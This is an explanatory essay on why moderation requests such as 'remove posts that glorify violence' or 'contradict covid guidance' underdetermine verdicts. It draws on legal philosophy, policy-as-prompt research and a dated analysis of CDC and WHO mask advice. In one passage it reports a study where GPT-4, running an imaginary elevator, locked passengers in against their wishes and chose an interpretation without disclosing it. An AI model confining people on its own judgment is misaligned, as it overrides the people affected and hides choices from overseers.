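# Why content moderation by broad category is hard to specify for an AI system

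## What a moderation rule asks of a machine

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform and removing, hiding or labelling whatever breaks the platform's rules. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning classifiers are now the first line of moderation on almost all the major social networks, and people mostly review edge cases, hear appeals and label training data.

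The natural way to tell moderation software what to look for is to name a kind of content, such as hate speech or medical misinformation. Such an instruction is a *category request*, and it doesn't settle which posts belong to that kind. To act on it, a system needs a written *policy* that states what the category covers and what is exempt, definitions of the policy's terms, and the outside authority and date the policy refers to. Together these form the *specification*, which is enough to determine the correct *verdict* on every post, which is whether the post violates the policy.

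Even the published policy contains far more detail than a category's name. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 26,298 words in Meta's policy. Only 1,854 of them describe the categories, and the rest give the rationale and detailed rules.

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Moderation matters to the field because a system has to apply a short request in ordinary language to cases that the person who wrote it never considered. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) uses moderation as its worked example. It divides alignment into a technical part, how to encode values in a system reliably, and a normative part, which values to encode, and moderation is difficult in both.

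### Three requests

The rule "remove posts that contradict the health agency's covid guidance" depends on a text that someone else writes and revises. The nearest rule now in force is YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy*, which bars content that poses a serious risk of egregious harm by contradicting the guidance of the "local health authority". YouTube has retired its separate covid rules, but the general policy still applies to infectious diseases such as measles. An earlier version of the page named the World Health Organization alongside the local authorities, so the list of authorities has changed too. YouTube also warns that it may take time to update the policy after new guidance comes out, and during that delay a post can agree with the agency and still break the rule.

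In the rule *Remove posts that glorify violence*, the difficult word is "glorify". X's *Violent Content* (2025) defines glorification as "glorifying, praising, or celebrating acts of violence where harm occurred", which repeats the word it is meant to explain. X limits the reach of some violent speech instead of removing it, for instance when the context is self-defence, military conflict or outrage at the perpetrators of major harm. It allows song lyrics and film quotations that express a viewpoint without instigating real violence.

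An exemption overrides removal because of who speaks, who is depicted or why the post matters to the public. A request to "exempt political and historical figures" does not say whether "figures" means the people who post or the people in the picture. In rare cases, X leaves up a rule-breaking post from an elected or government official, behind a notice. That wording would not cover a quotation from a dead dictator, which would need another ground for exemption. Meta weighs public interest post by post. Its *Our approach to newsworthy content* reports 68 allowances on this basis in the year to June 2022, 13 of them for posts by politicians.

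### From upload to verdict

Suppose a user in Canada uploads a short clip of a foreign senator telling a hearing that masks do nothing against covid. The caption reads "Finally."

Software first turns the clip into something a model can process. In the system that Lu, Li and colleagues built at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu (*Case as Judge*, 2026), speech recognition transcribes the audio and a second program extracts any text in the images. A filter often comes next. For domains such as self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers in its own products to pick out content that might belong to the domain, and a slower reasoning model then examines that content against the full policy (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

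Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta, give the standard formulation of this examination. The model receives an instruction $I$, a policy $P$ and the content $C$, joined into one input. It estimates

$$p = \Pr(y = 1 \mid I, P, C),$$

where $y = 1$ means that the content violates the policy. The verdict is "violates" if $p$ is at least some threshold $\tau$. Engineers set $\tau$ on a set of already labelled posts, according to how many mistakes of each kind they will tolerate. The platform then removes the clip, restricts it, leaves it alone or passes it to a human reviewer, and the user may appeal.

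In models that write out their reasoning first, the number $p$ often isn't the graded measure of doubt it appears to be. Liu and colleagues found that the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 because the model has usually reached a conclusion in its reasoning before it produces the label. The clustering leaves few intermediate values for a threshold to separate. They tried having the model answer, check some narrower questions and answer again. On one task, the share of violations it could catch while keeping 90 percent of its flags correct rose from 5 to 59 percent.

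The model has to guess anything it is not given. The template that Liu and colleagues publish has fields for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. For the senator's clip, the stated country suggests which health authority is local, though the viewers may live elsewhere. The account data don't show whether the man on screen holds office, or whether "Finally" is approving or sarcastic. Unless the policy text quotes the current guidance, the model has to rely on its training data, which end at a date called the *training cutoff*.

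Meta's *Violence and incitement* policy has a separate list of standards that need "additional information and/or context to enforce". For example, Meta removes a veiled threat only when a signal in the post is combined with outside evidence, such as a report from the target or confirmation from local experts that violence could be imminent. A model that sees only the post lacks the information to apply this rule.

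### Trained classifiers and policies in the prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, compares the two main ways to get a policy into a model. In the older pipeline, staff turn the policy into guidelines, annotators label examples by those guidelines, and engineers train a model on the labels. The result is a *classifier*, with the policy fixed in its training data. Such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI writes; it infers the rule from what the examples under each label have in common. Under *policy-as-prompt*, a language model receives the policy as text along with each post, with no labelled dataset in between.

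The difference shows when the policy changes. Say the platform decides that footage of public hearings is now exempt. With a classifier, staff must revise the guidelines, annotators must produce new labels, and engineers must retrain. Many of the old labels are now wrong, and Palla and colleagues note that going back to relabel them is often impractical. Liu and colleagues give a sense of the time involved. Policy staff label a few hundred examples, training the expert reviewers takes a couple of months, and the reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need correction. A few thousand good labels usually take several months. (The same paper offers some relief: reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands.)

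With policy-as-prompt, someone can add a sentence about hearings to the policy, and the new rule applies to the next post. This speed is a real advantage, but Neumann and colleagues point out that it still depends on how quickly the new prompt can be drafted and tested before release. Testing matters because a model can react to changes in wording or formatting that weren't meant to change the policy. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, several versions of the same policy and had it classify requests that users had typed into a music service. Bullet points gave the highest accuracy and wordy descriptions the lowest. A version with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing both averaged about 79 percent, but they produced different verdicts on some of the same requests, which the averages don't show.

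Policy-as-prompt also takes more compute. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of total compute in some launches, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models. For these reasons, a small classifier often filters posts first, and a policy change may require updating both systems. If the classifier still applies the old definition of a category, the posts that the new wording was meant to catch never reach the reasoning model.

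Lu and colleagues try a third arrangement, a library of decided cases. Their system finds the precedents most similar to a new post and labels the post by a vote among them. Moderators can then change the policy by relabelling the affected precedents, without changing the model. This can require a lot of relabelling. When the researchers simulated a policy change with four new exemptions, the correct label changed for 10,000 of their 50,000 posts.

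### Counting the errors

A *false positive* is a permitted post that the system removes, and a *false negative* is a violating post that it leaves up. Because most posts on most platforms break no rule, a system can classify nearly all posts correctly even when most of its removals are false positives.

A hypothetical system reviews a million posts, of which 1 percent violate the policy, and correctly judges 95 percent of the violating posts and 95 percent of the permitted ones.

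| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Permitted | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 59,000 removals, 49,500, or about 84 percent, are false positives. The system has the same error rate on permitted and violating posts, but there are 99 times as many permitted posts. To reduce wrong removals to half of all removals while still catching 9,500 violations, it would have to misjudge fewer than 1 in 100 permitted posts. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a system that removed nothing would be 99 percent accurate.

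Results on real traffic are similar but less extreme. In a random sample of 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7 percent to be violations, and 45 percent of the posts the best model flagged were permitted. Bluesky's own system flagged no permitted posts in that sample but caught only 12 percent of the violations. Which is better depends on how harmful a wrong removal is compared with a missed violation. The rule "Remove posts that glorify violence" doesn't specify this, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide.

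### Three sources of failure

The table assumes that every post has a right verdict. Often that is the very thing in doubt.

**The rule was never fully stated.** The covid request does not settle whether the uploader of the senator's clip contradicts the guidance or merely passes on a contradiction. Until someone decides, $p$ is an estimate of something that has no value yet. YouTube's policy gets closer, since it mentions legislative proceedings, but under it YouTube only "may" make an exception for them. Some of this vagueness is careless, and more drafting would fix it. Some comes with ordinary words, because nobody has settled in advance how they apply to unforeseen cases. Philosophers of law call this property *open texture*. A model returns a verdict anyway, and its guesses can be skewed in one direction. When given only the category descriptions, the models that Majumdar and colleagues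 tested flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging.

**People disagree about what the rule should be.** In their notes on a Harvard AI safety course, Yang and Crosier Samuel describe a class debate about a real Facebook post that showed a picture of the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels with a quotation from him. The user said the post was meant to criticize false information. The class split almost evenly. Part of the argument was about the wording of Meta's policy and whether the post "praised" or "represented" a Nazi. But some students wanted the post removed because a reader who did not know the source might take it for an inspirational quote, and their objection was about whom the rule should protect. A clearer policy would have settled whether the post was allowed, but it would not have changed these students' minds. Platforms disagree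 in the same way. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small policy-reading model, notes that one platform may forbid what another permits or even promotes.

In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a talk, Dave Willner argues that agreeing on values is easier than sorting posts by them. His example is that people can agree breastfeeding photographs should stay up on Facebook and still find them hard to classify. His argument seems right for breastfeeding, but it is less convincing for Goebbels.

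An AI system can fail by misapplying a clear rule. For example, if the policy explicitly exempts all footage of public hearings and the input identifies a clip as such footage, removing the clip is a mistake. It is also a mistake for the verdict to change because someone changed the policy's punctuation. Better models and testing can reduce only this kind of failure.

All three look alike from outside, because in each case a post is gone and somebody thinks it should have stayed. Palla and colleagues warn that under policy-as-prompt even the operator may struggle to tell whether a bad outcome came from the policy's language, the model's interpretation of it or some interaction of the two. The usual check, comparing the model's decisions with human labels, does not distinguish them either. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) tests more than 193,000 model decisions on content from Reddit communities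 against the written rules instead of against what moderators had done. Most of the apparent false negatives were decisions that the rules supported. The moderators had also drawn on precedent and local custom, so a model's decision could differ from their labels and still follow the policy.

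## Arguments from language and law that a category's name does not settle its cases

Lawyers and philosophers were arguing about what general words leave undecided long before anyone gave such words to a machine. Their arguments are easier to judge against a single case, so this section uses the request "remove posts that glorify violence", with no definitions, exemptions or examples attached.

### Open texture

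The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in a 1945 paper that Shapiro and Roberts quote at length in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019). Waismann imagines someone who says that there is a cat next door, then goes to look and finds one. Suppose the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Past use of the word "cat" does not determine whether it was a cat with strange properties or something else. Shapiro and Roberts define a predicate $P$ as having open texture if there could be an object $a$ such that neither the established use of $P$ nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether $P$ applies to $a$.

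Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people apply them inconsistently, and a stipulation can fix that, such as counting a man as tall if he is at least 1.835 meters. "Gold" already had a precise definition, yet Waismann could describe a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but also gave off a new sort of radiation. He wrote that with such a word "we can never fill up all the possible gaps".

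Much of the trouble with the request is only vagueness, which a policy writer can resolve by stipulating whether a shove counts as violence or a thumbs-up as glorifying it. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture tends to surface when something speakers took for granted stops being true. The word "mother" picked out one woman until technology made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth. Similarly, realistic footage of a massacre used to imply that a massacre had happened or that a film crew had staged one. Now a user can generate such footage in minutes and cheer at it, knowing that nobody died. Speakers have never had to settle whether that user glorifies violence. The platform can add a rule about generated footage, but that rule will have gaps too.

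Some philosophers exempt words like "gold" from open texture because they think science can discover where the boundaries of those words lie, but no science can do this for "glorify". *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes a more relevant objection, that Waismann fails to keep questions about meaning apart from questions about knowledge. If somebody posts a gunman's portrait with the caption "Legend", there is usually a fact about whether the poster meant it, so the model's problem is missing information rather than open texture. The generated massacre is a case of open texture because the model could know everything about the post and there might still be no right verdict until someone chose one.

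The argument also shows only that such posts are possible. Waismann said of his strange gold that it "might happen, and that is enough". It is enough for a point about language, but a platform would want to know what share of its posts its categories leave unsettled, and a thought experiment cannot measure that.

### Vehicles in the park

The standard legal example comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), which imagines a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate at all. Around the core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. In these cases, he wrote,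 "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him", and the classifier he had in mind was a human judge. The judge can't deduce the answer, because deduction can start only once somebody has decided what "vehicle" covers. Judging one decision better than another requires some view of what the rule ought to achieve.

Hart also described a bad way to decide, in which a judge picks out a few features of an ordinary car (it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself) and treats them as the test for every case. The judge must then ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles, regardless of what is good for the park. A trained classifier can make a similar mistake. If most of its examples of glorified violence contain weapons, blood and cheering, it may flag a noisy battle re-enactment and miss a calm, well-written tribute to a murderer.

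Hart did not conclude from this that rules are empty. "Even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines", he wrote, against the American legal "realists", who in his view had spent too long on difficult appeals. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, connects this complaint with what statisticians call a selection effect, because the disputes that people take to court are a skewed sample of all the situations that a law covers. The moderation decisions that reach the newspapers are skewed in the same way, so a long list of them is poor evidence about how many posts are hard to judge. "Glorify violence" does have a core of clear cases, such as "More of this, please" posted in earnest above footage of a real massacre.

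Schauer notes that some legal language is all penumbra, with no core of clear cases, and gives "unreasonable" searches as an example. The request "Remove harmful posts" would come close to that.

### When the words are clear and the result is wrong

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, attacked the idea of a core of clear cases, which had looked like the safest part of the theory. Fuller, who taught law at Harvard, asked what happens if local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it's far from obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park should keep it out. In his view, people find the rule easy to apply to ordinary cars only because they already see what the rule is for.

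Schauer thinks Fuller's other example is better, since one can quibble about whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle. In this example, a statute makes it an offense to sleep in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but hadn't yet fallen asleep. The statute's wording covers the passenger but not the man with the blanket, although the statute was meant for people like him. Covering the passenger is *over-inclusion*, where a rule's wording includes cases that its purpose does not. Omitting the other man is *under-inclusion*, where the wording leaves out cases that the purpose includes.

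A request to remove posts that glorify violence covers some posts it shouldn't and misses some it should cover. Suppose a regimental association posts a photograph of soldiers who stormed a beach in 1944, with the caption "Heroes, every one." The soldiers killed people and the caption praises them for what they did, so the plain wording covers the post, though hardly anybody who makes such a request wants it removed. Another user posts a dry account of how an attacker chose his target and got past the guards. The wording doesn't cover this post because it doesn't glorify the attack, but it may do more than praise would to bring about the next one.

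A better definition of "glorify" won't fix this, because nobody doubted what the word meant. Schauer distinguishes such cases from open texture in language because the wording is clear but applying it gives the wrong result. He cites a federal statute against obstructing the mail, which the Supreme Court declined to apply to an officer who had arrested a mail carrier. In such cases, somebody has to write an exception or have the authority to depart from the text.

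Schauer is wary of granting that authority. He argues that a legal system should sometimes accept a bad result rather than let every judge, bureaucrat or police officer rewrite a rule to fit their own, possibly mistaken, view of what is best. His worry applies fairly well to moderation, because a platform that lets a model spare the regimental association on grounds of purpose also lets the model decide which other people who have killed count as heroes.

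### Deciding in advance or afterwards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of two kinds of law. A rule gets its content before people act ("no images of dead bodies"), while a standard gets its content when someone judges the act afterwards ("no glorification"). Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to apply, both for the adjudicator and for anyone trying to work out what is allowed.

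Say that a rule costs $D$ more to draft than a standard, and saves $s$ each time somebody applies it. Over $n$ cases the rule is cheaper when

$$n s > D.$$

If a rule takes 500 extra hours to draft and saves one minute per post, it recovers the extra time after 30,000 posts. A large platform reaches that number quickly, which favors rules. But only posts that the particular rule applies to count, and a clause on re-enactments of medieval battles may never save enough time to make up for its drafting. This calculation also leaves out the harm from over-inclusion and under-inclusion, which can outweigh the time saved.

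Language models strengthen the case for standards, because a model can apply one without taking up a trained person's time. They are less help to the people who post. Kaplow's second point is that conduct follows rules more closely than standards when people can easily find out beforehand how a rule applies to them. A model's speed in judging a tribute to a resistance fighter does not help a user who wonders beforehand whether she may post it. Kaplow also distinguishes the timing of a decision from the amount of detail. A policy can run to many pages and still leave moderators to decide what "glorify" means post by post.

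The LessWrong post *Just Make a New Rule!* defends starting with a short rule and patching it as problems appear, though it discusses human societies rather than platforms. Paint makers, for example, stopped using lead after a ban in 1978. Some paints still contained mercury, but that stopped after a second ban in 1991. Two rules were enough because the manufacturers wanted to sell paint and had no wish to spread heavy metals. The post gives tax law as a counterexample, because people want to keep their money and will look for ways around each new clause.

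Like the taxpayers, people who admire an attack have a stake in what the rule forbids, because they want to publish praise. A commenter on *Just Make a New Rule!* shows where patching leads with such people. A moderator bans "moron", then "idiot", then "numbskull", and eventually bans calling anyone a child. The next day somebody posts a family photograph and mentions his children. The list now covers harmless posts and still misses most insults. Falling back on "no insulting people" brings back the judgment calls that the list was supposed to avoid. Patching probably works for the many users who have no stake in the forbidden thing, such as a film fan who needs to know whether battle scenes are allowed.

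### One sentence, five speakers

The wording of the post, like the wording of the request, can also create difficulty. Philosophers distinguish using an expression from mentioning it. Someone who writes that Paris is crowded uses the word "Paris" to talk about a city, while someone who writes that "Paris" has five letters mentions the word. In moderation, the distinction is looser and separates asserting something from quoting, reporting or criticizing it.

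J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words*, the published version of his 1955 Harvard lectures, distinguishes uttering a sentence with a certain meaning from what the speaker does in uttering it, such as warning, promising or praising. It distinguishes both from the effect on the audience. "Glorify" names something a speaker does with words, so a list of forbidden sentences can't define it.

Take the sentence "The bombers are heroes."

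| Speaker | The post | What the speaker is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | The sentence above a photograph of the bombed market | Praising the attack |
| Reporter | The sentence in quotation marks, with the name of the group's spokesman | Reporting that the group praised it |
| Historian | The sentence below a scan of the old newspaper that printed it | Documenting what people believed |
| Satirist | The sentence in the mouth of a cartoon politician | Mocking people who talk like this |
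| Victim | The sentence above a photograph of the bombed market | Showing what a stranger wrote to her that morning |

Quotation marks and a scanned page show that the reporter and the historian are mentioning the sentence. Experiments are needed to determine how reliably models detect such signals. The satirist is harder to classify because he isn't quoting anybody. He uses the sentence without asserting it, and a reader who misses the joke will take him for a supporter.

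The victim's post is identical to the supporter's, so a system that bases its decision only on the post must treat both the same way and get one of them wrong. To do better, it would need information about who the poster is or what she posts next.

Quoting a statement instead of asserting it does not guarantee innocence either. A supporter can use the reporter's format and quote the spokesman every day to a sympathetic audience. If the request is meant to prevent imitation, the effect on readers is what matters, and a reporter with a million readers may bring the sentence to more would-be bombers than a supporter with twelve followers. The request is worded in terms of the act, although the person who wrote it may have cared mainly about the effect.

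### Gaps that people fill from shared norms

A person who received the bare request would still handle most of that table without asking for help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain this competence through the economics and law of contracts. A complete contract would specify what happens for every action in every state of the world, but in practice two parties can't write one. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday has no term for a hurricane that wipes out the crop. The parties fail to foresee some events and find others too expensive to write down. They leave out facts that no court could verify, and sometimes they deliberately leave a gap for a court to fill when more is known.

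Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons. A moderation policy is also incomplete, because its writers can't imagine every post and nobody can easily verify facts such as a poster's sincerity.

Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The reward does not account for vases, so the robot knocks over one in its path. A human worker whose contract also omits vases would walk around it, because she takes the contract to include *implied terms*. If she broke the vase, she would expect to pay for it, lose her reputation or feel ashamed. In the same way, a newly hired moderator would leave the regimental photograph alone because she would know what her employer and the public would think if she removed it.

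Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that writing the community's norms into the machine would not solve the problem, because it would be as hard as writing the complete contract. The boxes might hold urgent medical supplies, in which case nobody cares about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to the patients who need the supplies. They think the machine must be able to predict which actions the people around it would treat as wrong. This is a conjecture based on the analogy with contracts, and they report no experiment.

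The analogy is weakest for the most contentious moderation decisions. The vase is in one community at any given time, and a worker can learn what that community expects. A global platform has many communities, some of which regard the bombers as freedom fighters. Even if a model predicted every community's reaction perfectly, its predictions would only describe the disagreement, and someone would still have to choose a side.

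### Can a model read for purpose?

Fuller's argument can also support a more hopeful view. If people apply even easy rules by seeing what they are for, then a reader who is good at seeing purposes can do a lot with a short instruction. Language models have learned from a huge amount of human writing, including many arguments about what is a tribute and what is incitement, so they may well have picked up much of the ability that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called for in 2018. Nothing in Waismann or Hart rules this out, and I would expect it to work in cases like the regimental photograph.

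Reading a rule for its purpose can still go badly. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4, a model from 2023, in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A passenger told the model that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, the model locked them in to keep them safe. It later let them out, reasoning that further confinement risked more harm than good. This is one conversation with an old model, so it is little evidence of how often such things happen. But the model was plainly reading for purpose, and it chose among several defensible readings without telling anyone it had a choice. He, Nadeem and colleagues also found that models agreed more often when ambiguous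 rules were rewritten or when the models were told how to interpret them, which suggests that purpose alone had not led them all to the same reading.

A deeper difficulty is that a rule can have several purposes. Fuller mentions two for the park, quiet and the safety of people strolling. A noisy car threatens both, while a silent electric scooter threatens only safety. The request about violence might be meant to prevent imitation, spare the bereaved or reassure advertisers. The supporter's post conflicts with all three aims. A platform that cares most about the bereaved would probably allow the victim's post, but one that cares most about advertisers would not. A model can infer all of the aims and still have no way to tell which comes first. Stating the aims in the policy helps if the writer also ranks them.

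Fining the man with the blanket also raises a question of fairness, because it punishes someone who had not done what the statute forbids, whereas letting the dozing passenger go wrongs nobody. Hart mentions the view that a criminal statute should have the meaning that would first occur to an ordinary person, even if this sacrifices other values. A platform could similarly let a model use a rule's purpose to spare posts but never to remove them. The dry account of how the attacker got past the guards would then stay up until someone wrote a rule against it.

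### The same gaps for human moderators

The older arguments are about people. Waismann wrote about speakers and Hart about judges, and a human moderator who sees only the victim's sentence and photograph would have as much trouble classifying them as a model would. So the arguments can't show that a model must do worse than a person, and anyone who cites open texture against automated moderation has to explain why it wouldn't also affect human moderators.

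This defends the model but does not make the request any better. An instruction that does not determine a verdict is also a poor one for people, which is presumably one reason Meta's policy is so long.

People and models may differ more in the checks on each decision. He and colleagues list several that constrain legal interpretation: courts follow earlier rulings, higher courts review how lower ones read a statute, and legislatures leave records of their debates. They find few counterparts in the methods that developers use to train models on written principles. Moderation has somewhat more of these checks, since users can appeal and Xiaohongshu's library of decided cases serves partly as precedent. Human teams also have informal checks. A puzzled moderator can ask a colleague, and two moderators who understand "glorify" differently will make different mistakes. A single model that screens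 every post is more likely to repeat the same mistake, which does more damage but also makes the mistake easier to find.

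## Writing the three rules out in logic, with authorities, dates and exceptions

Writing one of the three requests as a formula reveals what it leaves open, because a formula with an empty slot can't be evaluated. This shows where the gaps are, and that different ways of filling them give different verdicts on the same post. It doesn't show how often a gap matters in practice.

### The health rule

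"Remove posts that contradict the health agency's covid guidance" becomes

$$\text{Remove}(x)\ \text{ if }\ \exists p\,\big[\text{Asserts}(x,p)\ \wedge\ \text{Contradicts}(p,\,G(a,j,t))\big].$$

In words, the rule is to remove post $x$ if it asserts some statement $p$ that contradicts $G(a,j,t)$, the guidance of authority $a$ for place $j$ at time $t$. Whoever writes the request must specify $a$, $j$ and $t$, as well as what counts as asserting and as contradicting.

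If the author had set $a$ to "the US government", $G$ would have been inconsistent in the spring of 2020. Shortly before the official advice on masks changed, President Trump told a White House briefing that people could wear a scarf and that it was "not a bad idea". PBS's *Should you wear mask in public if not sick with coronavirus* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, was still telling people on its website at the time that they did not need a mask if they weren't sick.

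Naming only the CDC is better, but the CDC sometimes defers to other bodies. In its key points for 12 March 2020, the CDC (2020) told readers to treat the states' case counts as the most up to date wherever they differed from its own. A user who followed this advice and posted a state's higher count would have contradicted the CDC's figure.

The place $j$ could be where the poster lives, where the reader lives or the place the post is about. Even after one of these is chosen, the guidance can depend on local conditions. The World Health Organization's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19*, published on 5 June 2020, lists grocery stores among the settings for public masking, but only for areas with widespread transmission and little capacity for measures such as distancing, contact tracing and testing. To work out what the document advised for one town, a moderation system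 would have needed to know the town's capacity for testing.

### Static and dynamic reference

Lawyers have long dealt with the time slot, because legislatures and regulators often adopt a text that another body wrote. For example, a building code may require whatever an engineering society's standard requires. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. A *static* reference adopts the text as it stood on one date, which sets $t$ to a constant. A *dynamic* reference adopts the text as the other body amends it, so $t$ is always the current date.

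Static references go out of date. Bremer (2013), in *Incorporation by Reference*, treats updating as a separate problem for American federal agencies, because the law prohibits them from making dynamic references. Bremer discusses workarounds, including confining the standards to appendices and guidance, and letting regulators accept an equivalent of the standard they adopted.

A dynamic reference stays current by giving another body the power to change the rule. In 1983 a federal court considered a Utah statute under which new rights and privileges took effect in the state automatically, as soon as federal bodies created them. The court objected that the statute gave those bodies "the power to make law for the State of Utah", according to the Utah Office of Administrative Rules in *More on Incorporation by Reference* (2010). State courts have often, though not always, rejected dynamic references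 to federal law for this reason. In *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, Larkin (2015) discusses the Lacey Act, which makes it a federal offense to trade in wildlife taken in violation of foreign law, so a foreign legislature can change what counts as a crime in the United States.

A platform whose rules refer to whatever a health agency currently advises gives that agency the power to decide which posts break them. The agency may not know it has this power, and it doesn't write its guidance with posts in mind. WHO, for example, addressed its June document to decision makers, health professionals and managers. The CDC described cloth face coverings as a "voluntary" measure, but a platform that refers to this advice turns it into a limit on what people may say about it.

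The case for a dynamic reference is still fairly strong in an epidemic. The agency knows more than the platform, and a static reference would have the platform enforcing advice that the agency had withdrawn. As a compromise, someone at the platform could approve each change before it takes effect. Legally, that is a series of static references, and it brings the delay that YouTube warns about in its medical policy.

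Even a dynamic reference leaves open whether $t$ is the date of publication or the date of review when a moderator reviews an old post. Criminal courts ordinarily apply the law that was in force when the defendant acted, since people can't obey a rule that doesn't exist yet. Removing a post punishes its author, but it also stops today's readers from seeing it, and today's guidance is what matters for them. A platform could use the date of review to decide whether the post stays up, and the date of publication to decide whether the author gets a penalty.

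### One post about masks, judged six times

On 15 March 2020, a user writes, "Everyone should wear a mask in shops." A moderator judges the post that day and reviews it on 15 April and 15 June.

When the user posted, the CDC's latest key points were three days old and listed face masks in community settings as a measure for people who were ill. In its guidance of 29 January, *Advice on the use of masks the community* (2020), WHO said a medical mask was "not required" for people without symptoms and did not recommend cloth masks "under any circumstance". It repeated both points on 19 March in *Advice on the use of masks in the community* (2020).

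The CDC changed its position on 3 April. Its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* (2020) advised people to wear them in public settings where it is hard to keep a distance, such as grocery stores and pharmacies. It cited new evidence that infected people without symptoms can spread the virus. The Los Angeles Times' *CDC recommends wearing face masks during coronavirus pandemic* (2020) gives the same date and contrasts the new advice with what the CDC had said "until now". The CDC repeated the recommendation a week later in *Use of Cloth Face Coverings to Help Slow the Spread of COVID-19* (2020), so it was in force at the April review. WHO revised its guidance on 6 April without advising the healthy public to wear masks. Its 5 June update was the first to tell governments to encourage the public to wear them.

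The table uses a loose test of contradiction. A post contradicts the guidance if it urges people to take a measure that the agency does not recommend for them.

| Guidance as it stood on | CDC | WHO |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March, when the user posted | Remove: masks in the community are for people who are ill | Remove: healthy people need no medical mask, and cloth masks are not recommended |
| 15 April, first review | Keep: cloth coverings in places such as grocery stores, since 3 April | Remove: still no advice that the healthy public wear masks |
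| 15 June, second review | Keep: same advice | Keep: masks in places such as grocery stores where the virus is spreading, since 5 June |

The request as worded supports both verdicts, whatever platforms did about such posts. For nine weeks, from 3 April to 5 June, the post agreed with one agency and contradicted the other. If the platform always uses the guidance from the date a post was published, the verdict stays at "remove" under both agencies, even in June, when both would endorse the post. A static reference to the text of 15 March gives the same result and would also require the platform to remove new posts that repeat the CDC's April advice.

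The verdicts are reversed for the opposite post, "Healthy people don't need masks in shops". A user who copied that sentence from the CDC's website in March would have been in violation when the post was reviewed in April.

The table changes again under a stricter test, where $p$ contradicts the guidance only if the two cannot both be right. "Everyone should wear a mask" is compatible with the CDC's statement that healthy people "do not need" one, just as a friend can think you should wear a tie to a dinner that doesn't require one. Under this test, the post stays up even in March.

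The result of this test also depends on which kind of mask the user meant, and the post only says "a mask". If "not recommended" means that WHO advised against cloth masks, a post urging people to wear them contradicted WHO in March. In April, a post urging people to wear surgical masks would have conflicted with the CDC, which said those masks must stay reserved for health workers.

### Silence, missing evidence, testimony and criticism

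The loose test is seriously flawed because it treats an agency's silence as disapproval. In its January guidance, WHO advised opening windows in homes where a suspected patient was isolating, but its list for the wider community did not mention ventilation. A post recommending open windows in shops would therefore fail the test. Programmers call this the closed-world assumption, meaning that anything missing from a database is taken to be false. It works for a railway timetable, where a missing 4:10 train means there is no 4:10 train, but health guidance isn't a complete list of good ideas.

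The strict test errs in the other direction, by allowing some dangerous posts. If somebody invents a poisonous cure this morning, no agency has had time to reject it, so a post promoting it doesn't contradict any agency's text. Platforms can deal with this by adding a separate rule against dangerous remedies that doesn't depend on what agencies have published.

Statements about missing evidence need similar care. Let $q$ be the claim that masks protect healthy people who wear them. In January WHO wrote that no evidence was available for $q$, which doesn't mean that $q$ is false. A post that asserts $q$ therefore doesn't contradict WHO, but a post that says studies have proved $q$ does. By June WHO was advising governments to encourage masks, but it wrote in the same document that there was "no direct evidence" on the effectiveness of universal masking of healthy people. This made the distinction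 awkward for any system that compares posts with documents, because a user who repeated that statement would have quoted WHO accurately but sounded like an opponent of its advice.

A personal story usually makes no general claim. "I wore a mask in every shop and caught covid anyway" is consistent with everything that either agency wrote, and WHO had warned that a mask alone does not give adequate protection. Some readers will conclude that masks are useless. To remove the post for that reason, the platform has to replace "asserts $p$" with something like "leads a typical reader to believe $p$" and define the typical reader. It would also be removing true reports by patients.

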